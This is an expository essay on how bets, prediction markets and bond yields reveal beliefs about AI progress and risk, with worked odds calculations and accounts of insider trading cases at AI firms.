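Caplan (2017) gives the terms of such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the Earth's surface then. Caplan's heirs can inherit the claim, and Yudkowsky's heirs inherit the debt if he leaves them more than $200.

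The credence at which this bet breaks even depends on the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. Let r be that rate and p the pessimist's credence that the world will end. Over 13 years, $100 now is worth 100(1 + r)¹³ dollars in 2030. He expects to repay 200(1 − p), so he breaks even when

p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2.

In 2026, Greg Colbourn accepted a similar but much shorter bet. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying him $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 on 1 January 2030. The table treats this as a four-year loan.

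| Real interest rate | Credence in doom needed for Yudkowsky's bet | Credence in doom needed for Colbourn's bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | none | 27% |

Even these figures assume that the pessimist has no other way to borrow. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the bet differs from any other loan. A bank can't collect after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could borrow at a real rate of 2 percent, that loan would be better than Caplan's, which costs about 5.5 percent a year. If his bank charged 8 percent, he should take Caplan's money. His credence in doom would make no difference in either case. Caplan's position is similar, because his other investments would also be worthless if the world ended. He called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent.

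Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan is weak evidence of what either man believes about AI, and Yudkowsky's own account is a further reason not to read much into his acceptance. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, so he proposed, half-jokingly, to use Caplan's luck to save the world. He also stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view.

Colbourn's bets are better evidence. Repaying double after four years amounts to a real interest rate of about 19 percent a year, which few people would accept if they expected to be alive to repay it. In an earlier bet, Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and Colbourn agreed to repay a larger sum if he was alive at the end of 2027. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence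 was at most five years away and about 90 percent likely to end in doom. When readers asked why he didn't take out an ordinary loan, he said he could get only loans secured on cryptocurrency, at about 10 percent. He also wanted the publicity, and said he had offered to bet up to $250,000. Publicity might explain a small bet, but someone who privately expected to survive would be unlikely to offer that much.

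Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. This is weaker evidence of insincerity than it sounds, because lenders limit unsecured loans and someone who thinks doom is 30 percent likely still thinks she will probably have to repay.

### Bets on what AI will be able to do

In April 2022, a widely read forum post gave more than a 30 percent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded by offering to bet against rapid progress. They listed seven milestones:

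- more than 80 percent on every task in MMLU, the test of academic knowledge
- more than 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- more than 80 percent on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students
- a training run that used an extreme amount of computing power or would cost $1 billion
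- a robot that could reliably handle the dishes at close to human speed
- a self-driving Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake in 100,000 miles

They would win if no more than one milestone was reached. One person took the bet for the start of 2026, with $500 on each side. Another, Nathan Helm-Burger, took the 2030 version and risked $1,500 to win $500.

These odds are weaker evidence of what the two sides believed than the argument around them suggested. To justify the bet, Helm-Burger needed a credence of at least 75 percent that AI would reach two milestones by 2030. Someone who agreed with the original post could easily have a lower credence, since the post claimed only a 30 percent chance of something related. Matthew Barnett answered that the milestones were much less demanding than dangerous AI, so anyone who thought such AI might be near should consider them much more likely.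 Critics replied that an AI system could take over the world without being able to wash dishes. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet, but took it because he needed only a 25 percent chance of winning to come out ahead on average.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu in December, and both paid Helm-Burger. They conceded before two milestones had clearly been met. GPT-4 averaged 86.4 percent on MMLU, for example, but the terms required more than 80 percent on each of the benchmark's 57 tasks. In a retrospective, Barnett found poor reasoning behind almost every milestone. He had trusted MATH's reputation for difficulty, then looked at the problems and found that about 80 percent were routine. Training compute had been doubling every six months, which would have been enough to cross his threshold. He still stood by his prediction about the dishes. On Manifold, he attributed the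 mistake to having timelines that were too long and not thinking carefully about the milestones.

His beliefs about the distant future also changed, though less than one might expect from his loss. His median date for AI that scored very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025, and for AI that radically transformed human life, from about 2070 to 2047. He had always thought there was a large gap between passing benchmarks and changing the economy, and the bet did not test that belief.

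*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* describes a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent AI safety thinkers, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. They bet no money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit", since log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

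Yudkowsky had put the chance of the medal at only "at least 16 percent", so his win does not show that he expected it. An observer who had trusted the two men equally and took their numbers at face value would now put two-thirds of her trust in him. Christiano first suggested an update of this size, then withdrew the suggestion because neither of them had thought about the question for long. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far beyond any system. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several systems got perfect scores a year later.

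Christiano's most useful step was to say in advance how the result would change his mind. He wrote that a gold medal would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. Otherwise, readers would have to guess how a bet on a mathematics contest relates to the bettors' larger disagreement.

By 2025, Besiroglu was betting on the other side. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI would write number theory papers good enough for a top journal, for at most $100,000 each. Litt gave him odds of 3 to 1, which implies that Litt thought this was at most 25 percent likely. Litt conceded with more than three years to go, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* (August 2026).

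The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, has a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they are betting on, from following the plot of a film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore needed to be at least 91 percent confident that AI would succeed. Marcus needed to be only 9 percent confident that it would fail, and the two warned readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

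The list of tasks also favors Marcus. Three of them require AI to produce prize-winning books, screenplays or scientific discoveries with little or no human help. If AI fails only at those, it completes seven tasks and Marcus wins. Scott Alexander, in a passage quoted on a wiki page about Miles Brundage, complained that Marcus's public statements make AI sound like mostly hype, yet Marcus could win this bet even after AI had made a Nobel-quality discovery. Both men have also promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so they risk only the choice of charity and some reputation.

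The bet is still open and runs until the end of 2027. Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and Taylor judged that prediction correct.

### Correcting for other motives

A bettor's reputation can matter more to her than the stake. Suppose she bets $100 at even odds. If the publicity is worth $200 to her whether she wins or loses, she should take the bet even if she is sure she will lose. If losing in public would hurt her as much as losing another $900, she should refuse unless she is at least 91 percent sure she will win. Readers of Econlib (2016) disagreed about how much humiliation the loser of a bet with Caplan risks. One called it the real penalty for losing, and another pointed out that Caplan has sworn an oath not to shame his opponents.

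Bettors may also use a bet to offset other risks. The economist Noah Smith makes this objection to Tabarrok's slogan in a post excerpted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, arguing that the risk of a bet depends on everything else the person owns. Tabarrok replied that most bets are hard to offset elsewhere, which is probably true of a bet on an Olympiad medal but less true of a bet on a market crash. Remmelt called his bet a hedge and planned to spend any winnings on organising resistance to weakened AI companies. If a dollar was worth twice as much to him after a crash, he broke even at a credence in a crash of 5/(5 + 2 × 25), or 9 percent, instead of 16.7 percent.

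The chance that the loser won't pay makes a bet less attractive to both sides. If MacAskill's side thought it had only an 80 percent chance of being paid after a win, it would need a 24 percent credence in explosive growth instead of 20 percent. In the doomsday bet, only Caplan bears this risk. If he thought there was a 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky or his heirs would fail to pay, he would expect $160 instead of $200. The bet would then beat other investments only if real interest rates stayed below about 3.7 percent.

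Better returns elsewhere can keep people out of bets they expect to win. If Helm-Burger had put his $1,500 into escrow, even a certain win would have earned him less than 4 percent a year, and one critic pointed out that an index fund would probably do better. People can avoid most of this cost by keeping their stakes invested until the bet settles. Barnett and Besiroglu also offered a series of two-year contracts, so nobody had to wait until 2030 for the first payment.

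Finally, AI may change how much a dollar matters to the bettors. The growth bettors adjust their payments for inflation, but this only preserves what the money can buy. If output per person rises by 15 percent in a year, the winners may already be so rich that $100,000 hardly matters to them. A bettor who would value a dollar half as much in that case needs a credence of 33 percent in such growth to accept odds of 4 to 1. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks. If he thinks such charities could do twice as much good with a dollar during explosive growth, he needs a credence of only 11 percent.

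## Prediction markets on AI

Two people who bet privately have to find each other, agree on terms and trust each other to pay. A prediction market handles this for them by offering standard *event contracts*. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest markets, a trader can buy Yes, which pays $1 if the event happens, or No, which pays $1 if it doesn't. If one trader offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, the exchange takes both payments, issues a contract to each and holds the dollar until the question settles. Either trader can sell the contract to someone else before then.

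Kalshi operates under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. Polymarket withdrew from the United States in 2022 after trouble with the CFTC, according to *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026). It kept an offshore exchange, where people trade in cryptocurrency, and later bought a licensed American firm so it could return.

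Manifold works in much the same way, but its traders mostly bet play money. Anyone can write a question, and its author usually decides the outcome. This makes Manifold a good place for odd or long-range questions that a regulated exchange would not list. With play money, traders have less reason to fear a loss or to spend time correcting a price that looks wrong.

Metaculus collects forecasts without any trading, so it is not a market. It scores them with a rule based on the logarithmic score, and its headline figure is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. People can submit forecasts even when they agree with everyone else, whereas traders have no reason to trade at a price they agree with. Wealth doesn't matter on Metaculus, but on an exchange someone with $50,000 can move a price much further than someone with $50.

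### One trade

In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed an 18 percent chance that Anthropic would be worth between $1.75 trillion and $2 trillion when it first sold shares to the public. That figure was the midpoint between the prices for buying and selling a Yes contract, and nobody could trade at 18 cents. A Yes contract cost 21 cents and a No contract cost 85 cents, and buying No at 85 cents amounts to selling Yes at 15 cents.

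Suppose Ann gave this range a 30 percent chance and bought 100 Yes contracts for $21. She would receive $100 if she was right, so she expected to gain $9. If she changed her mind a minute later and sold, she would get only $15 back, losing more than a quarter of her stake to the *spread*, the gap between the buying and selling prices.

The spread also limits what an observer can learn. Anyone whose credence lay between the two prices had no reason to buy either contract.

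| Valuation | Chance shown | Price of Yes | Price of No | Credences at which neither is worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 66% | 68.3¢ | 37.3¢ | 62.7% to 68.3% |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 18% | 21¢ | 85¢ | 15% to 21% |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 7% | 11.1¢ | 96.8¢ | 3.2% to 11.1% |

The 7 percent in the last row is compatible with any credence from 3 to 11 percent. Buying Yes on all seven valuation ranges would have cost $1.115 and returned at most $1, so the buying prices can't be read as probabilities.

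### A program that always quotes a price

Ann could trade at once because other people had already posted offers. On a question that few people follow, she might wait for days. In the early 2000s the economist Robin Hanson proposed a remedy, the *logarithmic market scoring rule*. A program stands ready to sell either contract at any time and raises the price of whichever one people buy. If traders have bought y Yes contracts and n No contracts, the price of the next Yes contract in dollars is

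e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where b is a number that the organiser chooses. With a larger b, it takes more money to move the price. The cost of any purchase is the amount by which it increases b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded, so the price of Yes is 50 cents. Ann has a credence of 0.7, so she buys Yes until the price reaches 70 cents. Bob has a credence of 0.4, so he then buys No until the price of Yes falls to 40 cents.

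| | Contracts | Cost | Result if the event happens | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 84.7 Yes | $51.08 | +$33.65 | −$51.08 |
| Bob | 125.3 No | $55.96 | −$55.96 | +$69.31 |
| Organiser | | | +$22.31 | −$18.23 |

Ann's gain if the event happens, 100 × ln(0.7/0.5), is 100 times the amount by which a forecast of 0.7 beats a forecast of 0.5 under the logarithmic score. Her loss if it doesn't happen, 100 × ln(0.5/0.3), is 100 times the amount by which 0.7 then scores worse than 0.5. The rule in effect pays each trader for improving on the previous trader's forecast. Because the logarithmic score is proper, a trader who cares only about her average gain and doesn't plan to trade again does best by moving the price to her credence.

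The organiser can lose at most b × ln 2, or $69.31 here, however many people trade. An organisation that wanted forecasts on a neglected question about AI could therefore decide in advance the most it would spend on them. Manifold uses a different formula for the same purpose.

### When a price is an average belief

The economist Charles Manski argued in a 2006 paper that a prediction market's price need not equal the traders' average belief, although people often read a price of 40 cents as a 40 percent chance. He assumed that traders care only about their average gain and that each has the same fixed budget. Under these assumptions, traders whose credence is above the price spend their whole budget on Yes, and those whose credence is below it spend theirs on No.

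The price in a prediction market can differ from the traders' average credence. Suppose 40 traders think there is a 95% chance that some AI system will pass a test this year, and 60 think there is a 35% chance. Each has $100. If a Yes contract is priced at 40 cents, the first group spends its $4,000 on 10,000 Yes contracts, and the second spends its $6,000 on 10,000 No contracts at 60 cents each. The market balances at 40 cents, although the average credence is 59%. In Manski's model, the price p equals the share of traders whose credence is above it, and the average credence can be anywhere between p² and 2p − p², which is 16% to 64% for a price of 40 cents.

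Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied the same year that few people bet everything they have on a small advantage. They assumed instead that the value of money grows as the logarithm of wealth, as in Bernoulli's model. A trader with wealth w and credence c then buys

w(c − p) / (p(1 − p))

Under one assumption about how traders treat risk, purchases of Yes and No contracts balance only when the price equals the traders' average credence, weighted by wealth. In the example, the price would be 59 cents. Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried other assumptions about risk and found that the price was usually within a few points of the average, with larger gaps when beliefs were widely spread or the price was near 0 or 1.

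Their assumption about behaviour is more realistic than Manski's, and for most questions the price is a fair guide to what the people with money in the market believe. But opinions about advanced AI are unusually far apart, which is when the models disagree most. Traders' wealth also affects the price. If each of the 40 believers had $200 instead of $100, the price in the logarithmic model would rise from 59 to 69 cents without anyone changing their mind. Traders who follow AI closely enough to bet on it may well be richer and more optimistic about it than people in general.

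### Waiting, fees and long odds

A price can also be too low because the buyer has to wait for her money. Suppose everyone agrees that an event is 90 percent likely, and a contract pays a dollar in three years if it happens. At 4 percent interest, a dollar in three years is worth 1/1.04³ today, or about 89 cents, so the contract is worth 0.9 × 89, or about 80 cents. An observer who ignored interest would underestimate the traders' credence by about ten points.

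The effect on No is just as large, and it can stop people from trading at all. In the same example, a No contract is worth only 9 cents. A new pair of contracts costs a full dollar but is worth only 89 cents, so people who agree on the probability won't create one. Two traders will create a pair only if their credences differ by at least 12.5 points, since each must expect to earn more than the bank would pay.

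The problem is worst for events that almost nobody expects. Someone certain that an event would not happen within three years would still pay no more than 89 cents for No. A few enthusiasts could therefore hold the price of Yes at 11 cents, and no sensible investor would bet against them. If the wait were one year, they could hold it at nearly 4 cents.

Exchanges can remove this distortion by paying interest on the money they hold. Kalshi began doing so in 2024, paying about 4 percent on both open positions and idle cash. In 2025 Polymarket introduced a 4 percent annual reward for holding positions, but only in selected long-running markets. A reader who wants to adjust a price for this distortion therefore has to check the contract's terms. Manifold's traders face a similar problem, because play money committed to a question about 2040 can't be used on one about next month. Metaculus forecasters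 don't have this problem because they stake nothing.

Fees add a smaller gap. Kalshi's standard fee in 2025 was 7 cents times the price in dollars times one minus that price. A buyer at 60 cents paid a fee of 1.7 cents, so she had to think the event was almost 62 percent likely to expect to break even. A buyer at 5 cents paid a third of a cent, but that was about 7 percent of her stake. Brokers that resell the contracts may charge more.

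Kalshi's contract on coding models also has a minimum price step of one cent, so traders can't express the difference between a chance of 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000. Polymarket allows finer distinctions, and its cheapest valuation contract cost 0.3 cents. Even so, a quoted chance of 1 or 2 percent on any exchange is weak evidence that someone believes the chance is that low.

### What people bet on

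Most of the money on AI goes to questions that settle quickly. In December 2025, The Information reported that bets on the release of OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. A typical release contract pays if a company publicly releases a named model by a certain date. Its price depends on marketing plans, safety testing and chip supply, as well as on whether the model works.

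Contracts about an absolute level of ability attract much less interest. Struct's *Will any AI model reach 1560 Coding Arena Score* shows a Polymarket contract on which 29 traders had bet $1,151. A single trader could have moved the price a long way with a few hundred dollars. Even this contract doesn't measure ability on a fixed scale, because Arena computes its scores from people's votes between pairs of models, so a model's score depends partly on the other models.

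The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket traders gave an 11 to 15 percent chance that OpenAI would announce AGI during 2026. Manifold's traders thought AGI equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. These figures do not conflict, because OpenAI's announcement and AGI's arrival are separate events. OpenAI could announce AGI while critics denied it, or build AGI without announcing it, or another laboratory could build it first. Up to 4 cents of the OpenAI contract's price could also reflect the year-long wait for a payout, unless the exchange paid interest on the position.

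Traders can also bet on which company will have the best model according to a particular ranking. *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026), published on a site that promotes betting, gives Polymarket prices from September 2026 for the best model at the end of the year. A contract on Anthropic cost 76 cents and one on OpenAI cost 9 cents. This market uses Arena's text ranking without the adjustment for style, so a company can gain from longer or more attractively formatted answers. Traders gave OpenAI a much better chance of leading a coding ranking.

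### The contract on the best coding model

Kalshi's coding contract uses LiveBench, a set of tests whose makers regularly rewrite the questions so that models can't rely on memorised answers. Under the full rules, in Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL*, a Yes contract on a company pays $1 if that company has the model with the highest "Coding Average" at 10:00 a.m. New York time on the stated date. If companies tie, their contracts split the dollar. Later corrections to the ranking don't count.

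In August 2026, Kalshi traders were paying almost 60 cents for Anthropic to have the top AI coding model on 31 December, according to SUN MEDIA's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led at the time with 85.99 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94. An eight-member expert panel gave median forecasts of 35.0 percent for Anthropic and 36.7 percent for OpenAI. Seven of the eight thought the most likely upset was a new model in OpenAI's Codex line, which specialises in programming.

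If the panel was right, a No contract on Anthropic that sold for about 40 cents had an expected value of 65 cents. A profit that large should attract buyers, so evidently either traders didn't share the panel's view or too few were paying attention. SUN MEDIA does not name the panellists or give their past accuracy, so it is hard to prefer their estimate to a price people were backing with money.

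The contract depends on which company is ahead, so neither number is a forecast of how good coding models will be. Anthropic would win if every company stopped improving its models in August, and the contract would pay the same dollar if every company's models became ten times as capable and Anthropic stayed slightly ahead. Models that are unreleased or that LiveBench has not yet tested don't count, however good they are. The price therefore combines beliefs about the models' ability, their release dates and what LiveBench's tests reward.

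A company without a contract could also win. SUN MEDIA counts nine contracts and reports that all of them would go to zero in that case. Kalshi's rules don't mention an unlisted winner, but their wording implies that every Yes would pay nothing and every No would pay $1, because no listed company would have the top model. In August, Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was fifth with 82.47 points, using a modified version of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The panel put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5 percent.

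Scaling these prices to add up to 100 percent, as readers often do with market prices and bookmakers' odds, would hide the chance that an unlisted company wins. Suppose a trader thinks Anthropic has a 60 percent chance of beating the other eight listed companies, and an unlisted company has a 9.5 percent chance of beating all nine. She should pay no more than about 54 cents (0.6 × 0.905) for a contract that pays $1 if Anthropic wins.

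An earlier set of prices suggests that traders gave little thought to outsiders. In June, Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* listed Anthropic at 62 percent, OpenAI at 31 and Google at 6, which left 1 percent for every other company. Someone who bought No on all three would have spent $2.01, and would get back $2 if one of them won or $3 if another company did. If she put the chance of another company winning at 9.5 percent, she would expect to make 8.5 cents, or about 4 percent in six months. After fees and the spread, she might earn more by leaving her money in the bank, so the price could stay wrong even if she noticed the error.

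Small differences in rules also make it risky to compare prices across exchanges. Struct's *will xai have the best ai model for coding* records a 2025 Polymarket contract on the same LiveBench ranking. That contract settled at noon instead of 10:00 and awarded a tie to the company whose name came first alphabetically. If traders on both exchanges give Anthropic a 55 percent chance of winning outright and a 5 percent chance of tying with OpenAI, its contract is worth 60 cents under Polymarket's rule and 57.5 cents under Kalshi's, even though the traders' beliefs about the models are the same.

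### Bets by people who may have known

Employees of AI companies may know the launch dates that prediction market traders are trying to guess. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and The Information found that four of the accounts had made more than $13,000 between them. Social media users also suspected insider trading in bets on the release of Google's Gemini 3.

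Polymarket's trades appear on a public ledger under pseudonyms, so outsiders can look for patterns. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a WIRED report on an analysis by the financial data company Unusual Whales. The company flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on each account's age and history and the size of the bet. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, traders using 13 wallets with no history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never bet from that wallet again.

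These bets suggest that insiders were trading, but some are stronger evidence than others. When the last wallet made its bet, newspapers were already reporting talks about Altman's return, so a bold reader could have made the same bet. The browser bets are harder to explain by public news. Judging them would also require knowing how many new wallets bet on the wrong date, because new accounts are common and some will win by luck. One person can also open many wallets, so the 60 wallets may belong to fewer than 60 insiders.

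WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff about the firing earlier that year. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades, so outsiders cannot match the firing to the flagged wallets. A spokesperson said OpenAI's policies forbid staff to use confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. The Information reported that other companies were extending their share-trading rules to cover prediction markets.

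The best-documented case of alleged insider betting at an AI developer involves Google. In May 2026, US authorities charged an engineer there over Polymarket bets on the company's 2025 "Year in Search" list, which he allegedly used inside information to place, making more than $1 million (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information*, 2026). Google placed him on leave and said that betting on confidential information broke its policy, according to Analytics Insight's *Google Engineer Accused in $1.2M Polymarket Insider Trade Probe*. Google also said that he had used a tool open to all employees. If so, thousands of people could have placed the same bets.

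### What the law forbids

In March 2026, the CFTC's enforcement director called it a "myth" that insider trading law did not apply to prediction markets. Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) sets out the agency's theory, which is called *misappropriation*. The agency must show that a person knowingly traded on important non-public information, or passed it to someone else, in breach of a duty of trust to its source. On this theory, an OpenAI engineer who bets on a launch date she learned at work breaks the law, but a stranger who works out the date from code on OpenAI's public website does not, because he owes the company no such duty.

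The theory also requires that event contracts fall under the law on derivatives. Davis Wright Tremaine's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Another Insider Trading Case Involving Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that the CFTC treats the search contracts as *swaps* because their value depends on events with economic consequences. The Google engineer's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the case, arguing that he was just gambling (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). He is also charged with wire fraud, which does not depend on whether the contracts are swaps.

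The same question arises in the prosecution of a US soldier accused of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, after helping to plan the operation. According to *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026), prosecutors call such contracts "inherently economic" and say that they qualify as swaps even under an appeals court's test. The trial is set for December (Law360, *Soldier's Maduro Raid Betting Case Set For December Trial*). A ruling that the contracts are not swaps would weaken the CFTC's claim to police bets on AI releases. The connection to an economic event is probably easier to show for a new OpenAI model than for a list of popular searches.

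The exchanges have become less tolerant of insider trading. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, who once praised the site because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". In March 2026 the company published rules against trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and against betting by people who can influence the result. GBH (2026) reports that Kalshi fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years. The terms of Kalshi's coding contract exclude anyone with important non-public information about the ranking.

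Enforcement should become easier in the United States. According to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026), a CFTC rule that takes effect on 29 January 2027 will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities.

### Do insiders improve a market?

Coplan's early remark contains a serious argument. A market is useful because it gathers information that people hold separately, and insiders have the best information. When an insider bets, the public price moves towards the truth. Banning insiders excludes the people who know most, so if traders obey the rules, Kalshi's prices reflect the beliefs of people who don't know what the laboratories are about to release.

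But someone has to lose what the insider wins. A simple model, which follows work by the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom in 1985, shows what happens next. Suppose a release this week has an even chance, and a dealer offers to buy and sell Yes contracts. One order in ten comes from an insider who knows the answer, and the others come from people who are as likely to buy as to sell. The probability of a release, given that someone has just bought Yes, is

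(0.1 + 0.45) / (0.1 + 0.45 + 0.45) = 0.55.

A dealer who wants to break even must therefore sell at 55 cents and, by the same reasoning, buy at 45. Outsiders lose 5 cents on each contract on average, which pays for the insiders' profit. If half the outsiders stop trading, insiders place 18 percent of the orders and the spread widens from 10 cents to 18. More outsiders then have reason to leave. At the extreme, only insiders want to trade, so no dealer will quote a price that the public could learn from.

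The model also supports the case for insiders. If insiders send 30 percent of the orders, three purchases in a row justify raising the probability from 50 to 86 percent. If they send none, and the others trade at random, the orders carry no information about the release. Which effect is larger depends on how many ordinary traders stay. Some people enjoy betting and will accept poor odds, which may be why release contracts attracted millions of dollars despite the suspicions.

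The benefit to the public also depends on the question. When insiders bet on GPT-5.2's release date, other people learn at most a few days early what OpenAI was about to announce. The employer may lose more than the public gains. Prosecutors in the Google case say that early disclosure could reduce advertising revenue and the value of a coordinated launch, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). Competing laboratories could also infer a launch date from prices or insiders' bets. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), which studied long-shot bets on Polymarket, warns of a similar risk for military operations: if speculators can spot insiders' bets, foreign intelligence agencies can too. Whether it is wrong for employees to profit from such knowledge is a separate moral question.

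An insider's knowledge would be far more useful to the public if it concerned what an unreleased system can do. But an insider could earn almost nothing from it in a market where 29 people have bet $1,151, and certainly not enough to justify risking her job. An organiser could raise the reward by using Hanson's rule with b set at 10,000, so that a trader who correctly moved the price from 50 to 95 percent would earn about $6,400. That would also pay employees to break confidentiality, so a laboratory that wanted to use its staff's knowledge would do better to run the market internally and decide whether to publish the price.

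## What saving, investing and working choices reveal

Few traders bet on how capable AI models will become, but millions of people stake far more on the future when they save for retirement, lend to a government or train for a profession. In the *revealed-preference* test, an observer infers a person's credence from such a choice by finding the probability at which it would just break even. The person has good reason to choose carefully and usually doesn't know that anyone is measuring her beliefs. But her savings, unlike a bet, have no written terms, so the observer has to guess what she wants from them.

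### Why expecting advanced AI should raise interest rates

The best-developed test uses real interest rates. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they thought it would enrich humanity or destroy it. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now. If many people expect either outcome, fewer will lend and more will want to borrow, so the interest rate rises until lending and borrowing balance.

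Suppose a person spends C dollars this year and expects to spend C(1 + g) next year. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth 1/C to her now and 1/(C(1 + g)) next year, which she marks down further by her impatience, ρ. If she lends a dollar at a real rate r, she gets back 1 + r dollars. She is indifferent between lending and spending when

1 + r = (1 + ρ) / E[1/(1 + g)],

where E means the average over the growth rates she thinks possible. If her impatience is 1 percent and she is sure of 2 percent growth, this gives 1.01 × 1.02 = 1.030, a real rate of about 3 percent. If she thinks there is a 20 percent chance of 30 percent growth, the average is 0.8/1.02 + 0.2/1.30 = 0.938, and the rate rises to about 7.7 percent.

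Her average forecast for growth is then 7.6 percent. If she were certain of that figure, she would want 8.7 percent interest. Uncertainty lowers the rate because she values repayment most if she stays comparatively poor.

If she also thinks there is a probability d that everyone will die before the loan is due, the right-hand side is divided by 1 − d. An extinction probability of just over 4 percent would raise the rate from 3 to 7.7 percent without any extra growth. A high rate would therefore not show whether investors expected faster growth or extinction.

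### What long-term yields can rule out

At the end of 2022, the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used interest rates in much the same way.

Yields have risen a lot since then. In August 2026, the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest at such an auction since 2001, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). Ten-year bonds of the same kind sold at 2.653 percent in September, the highest since 2008, according to 杨's *美国10年期通胀保值国债中标收益率创2008年危机来最高，需求不及预期*.

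Extending the one-year formula to longer bonds shows what these numbers can rule out. Suppose lenders are sure that growth will be 2 percent a year for five years, after which it will either jump to 30 percent a year or stay at 2 percent. The table gives the yield on a bond that makes a single payment at maturity, assuming logarithmic utility and 1 percent impatience.

| Credence in the jump | 10-year yield | 30-year yield |
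|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 16.3% | 26.1% |

Today's yields are far below what lenders would demand if they were confident of explosive growth. But if they gave it a 20 percent chance, the 30-year yield would rise by less than a percentage point. After 25 years of explosive growth, an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to a lender, so she values the bond almost entirely for the case where growth doesn't jump. The 20 percent chance therefore lowers the bond's price by about 20 percent, which adds little to the annual yield when spread over 30 years.

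A small change in the assumed impatience has just as large an effect. A 30-year yield of 2.97 percent implies a credence of about zero if lenders' impatience is 1 percent, but about 25 percent if they are not impatient at all.

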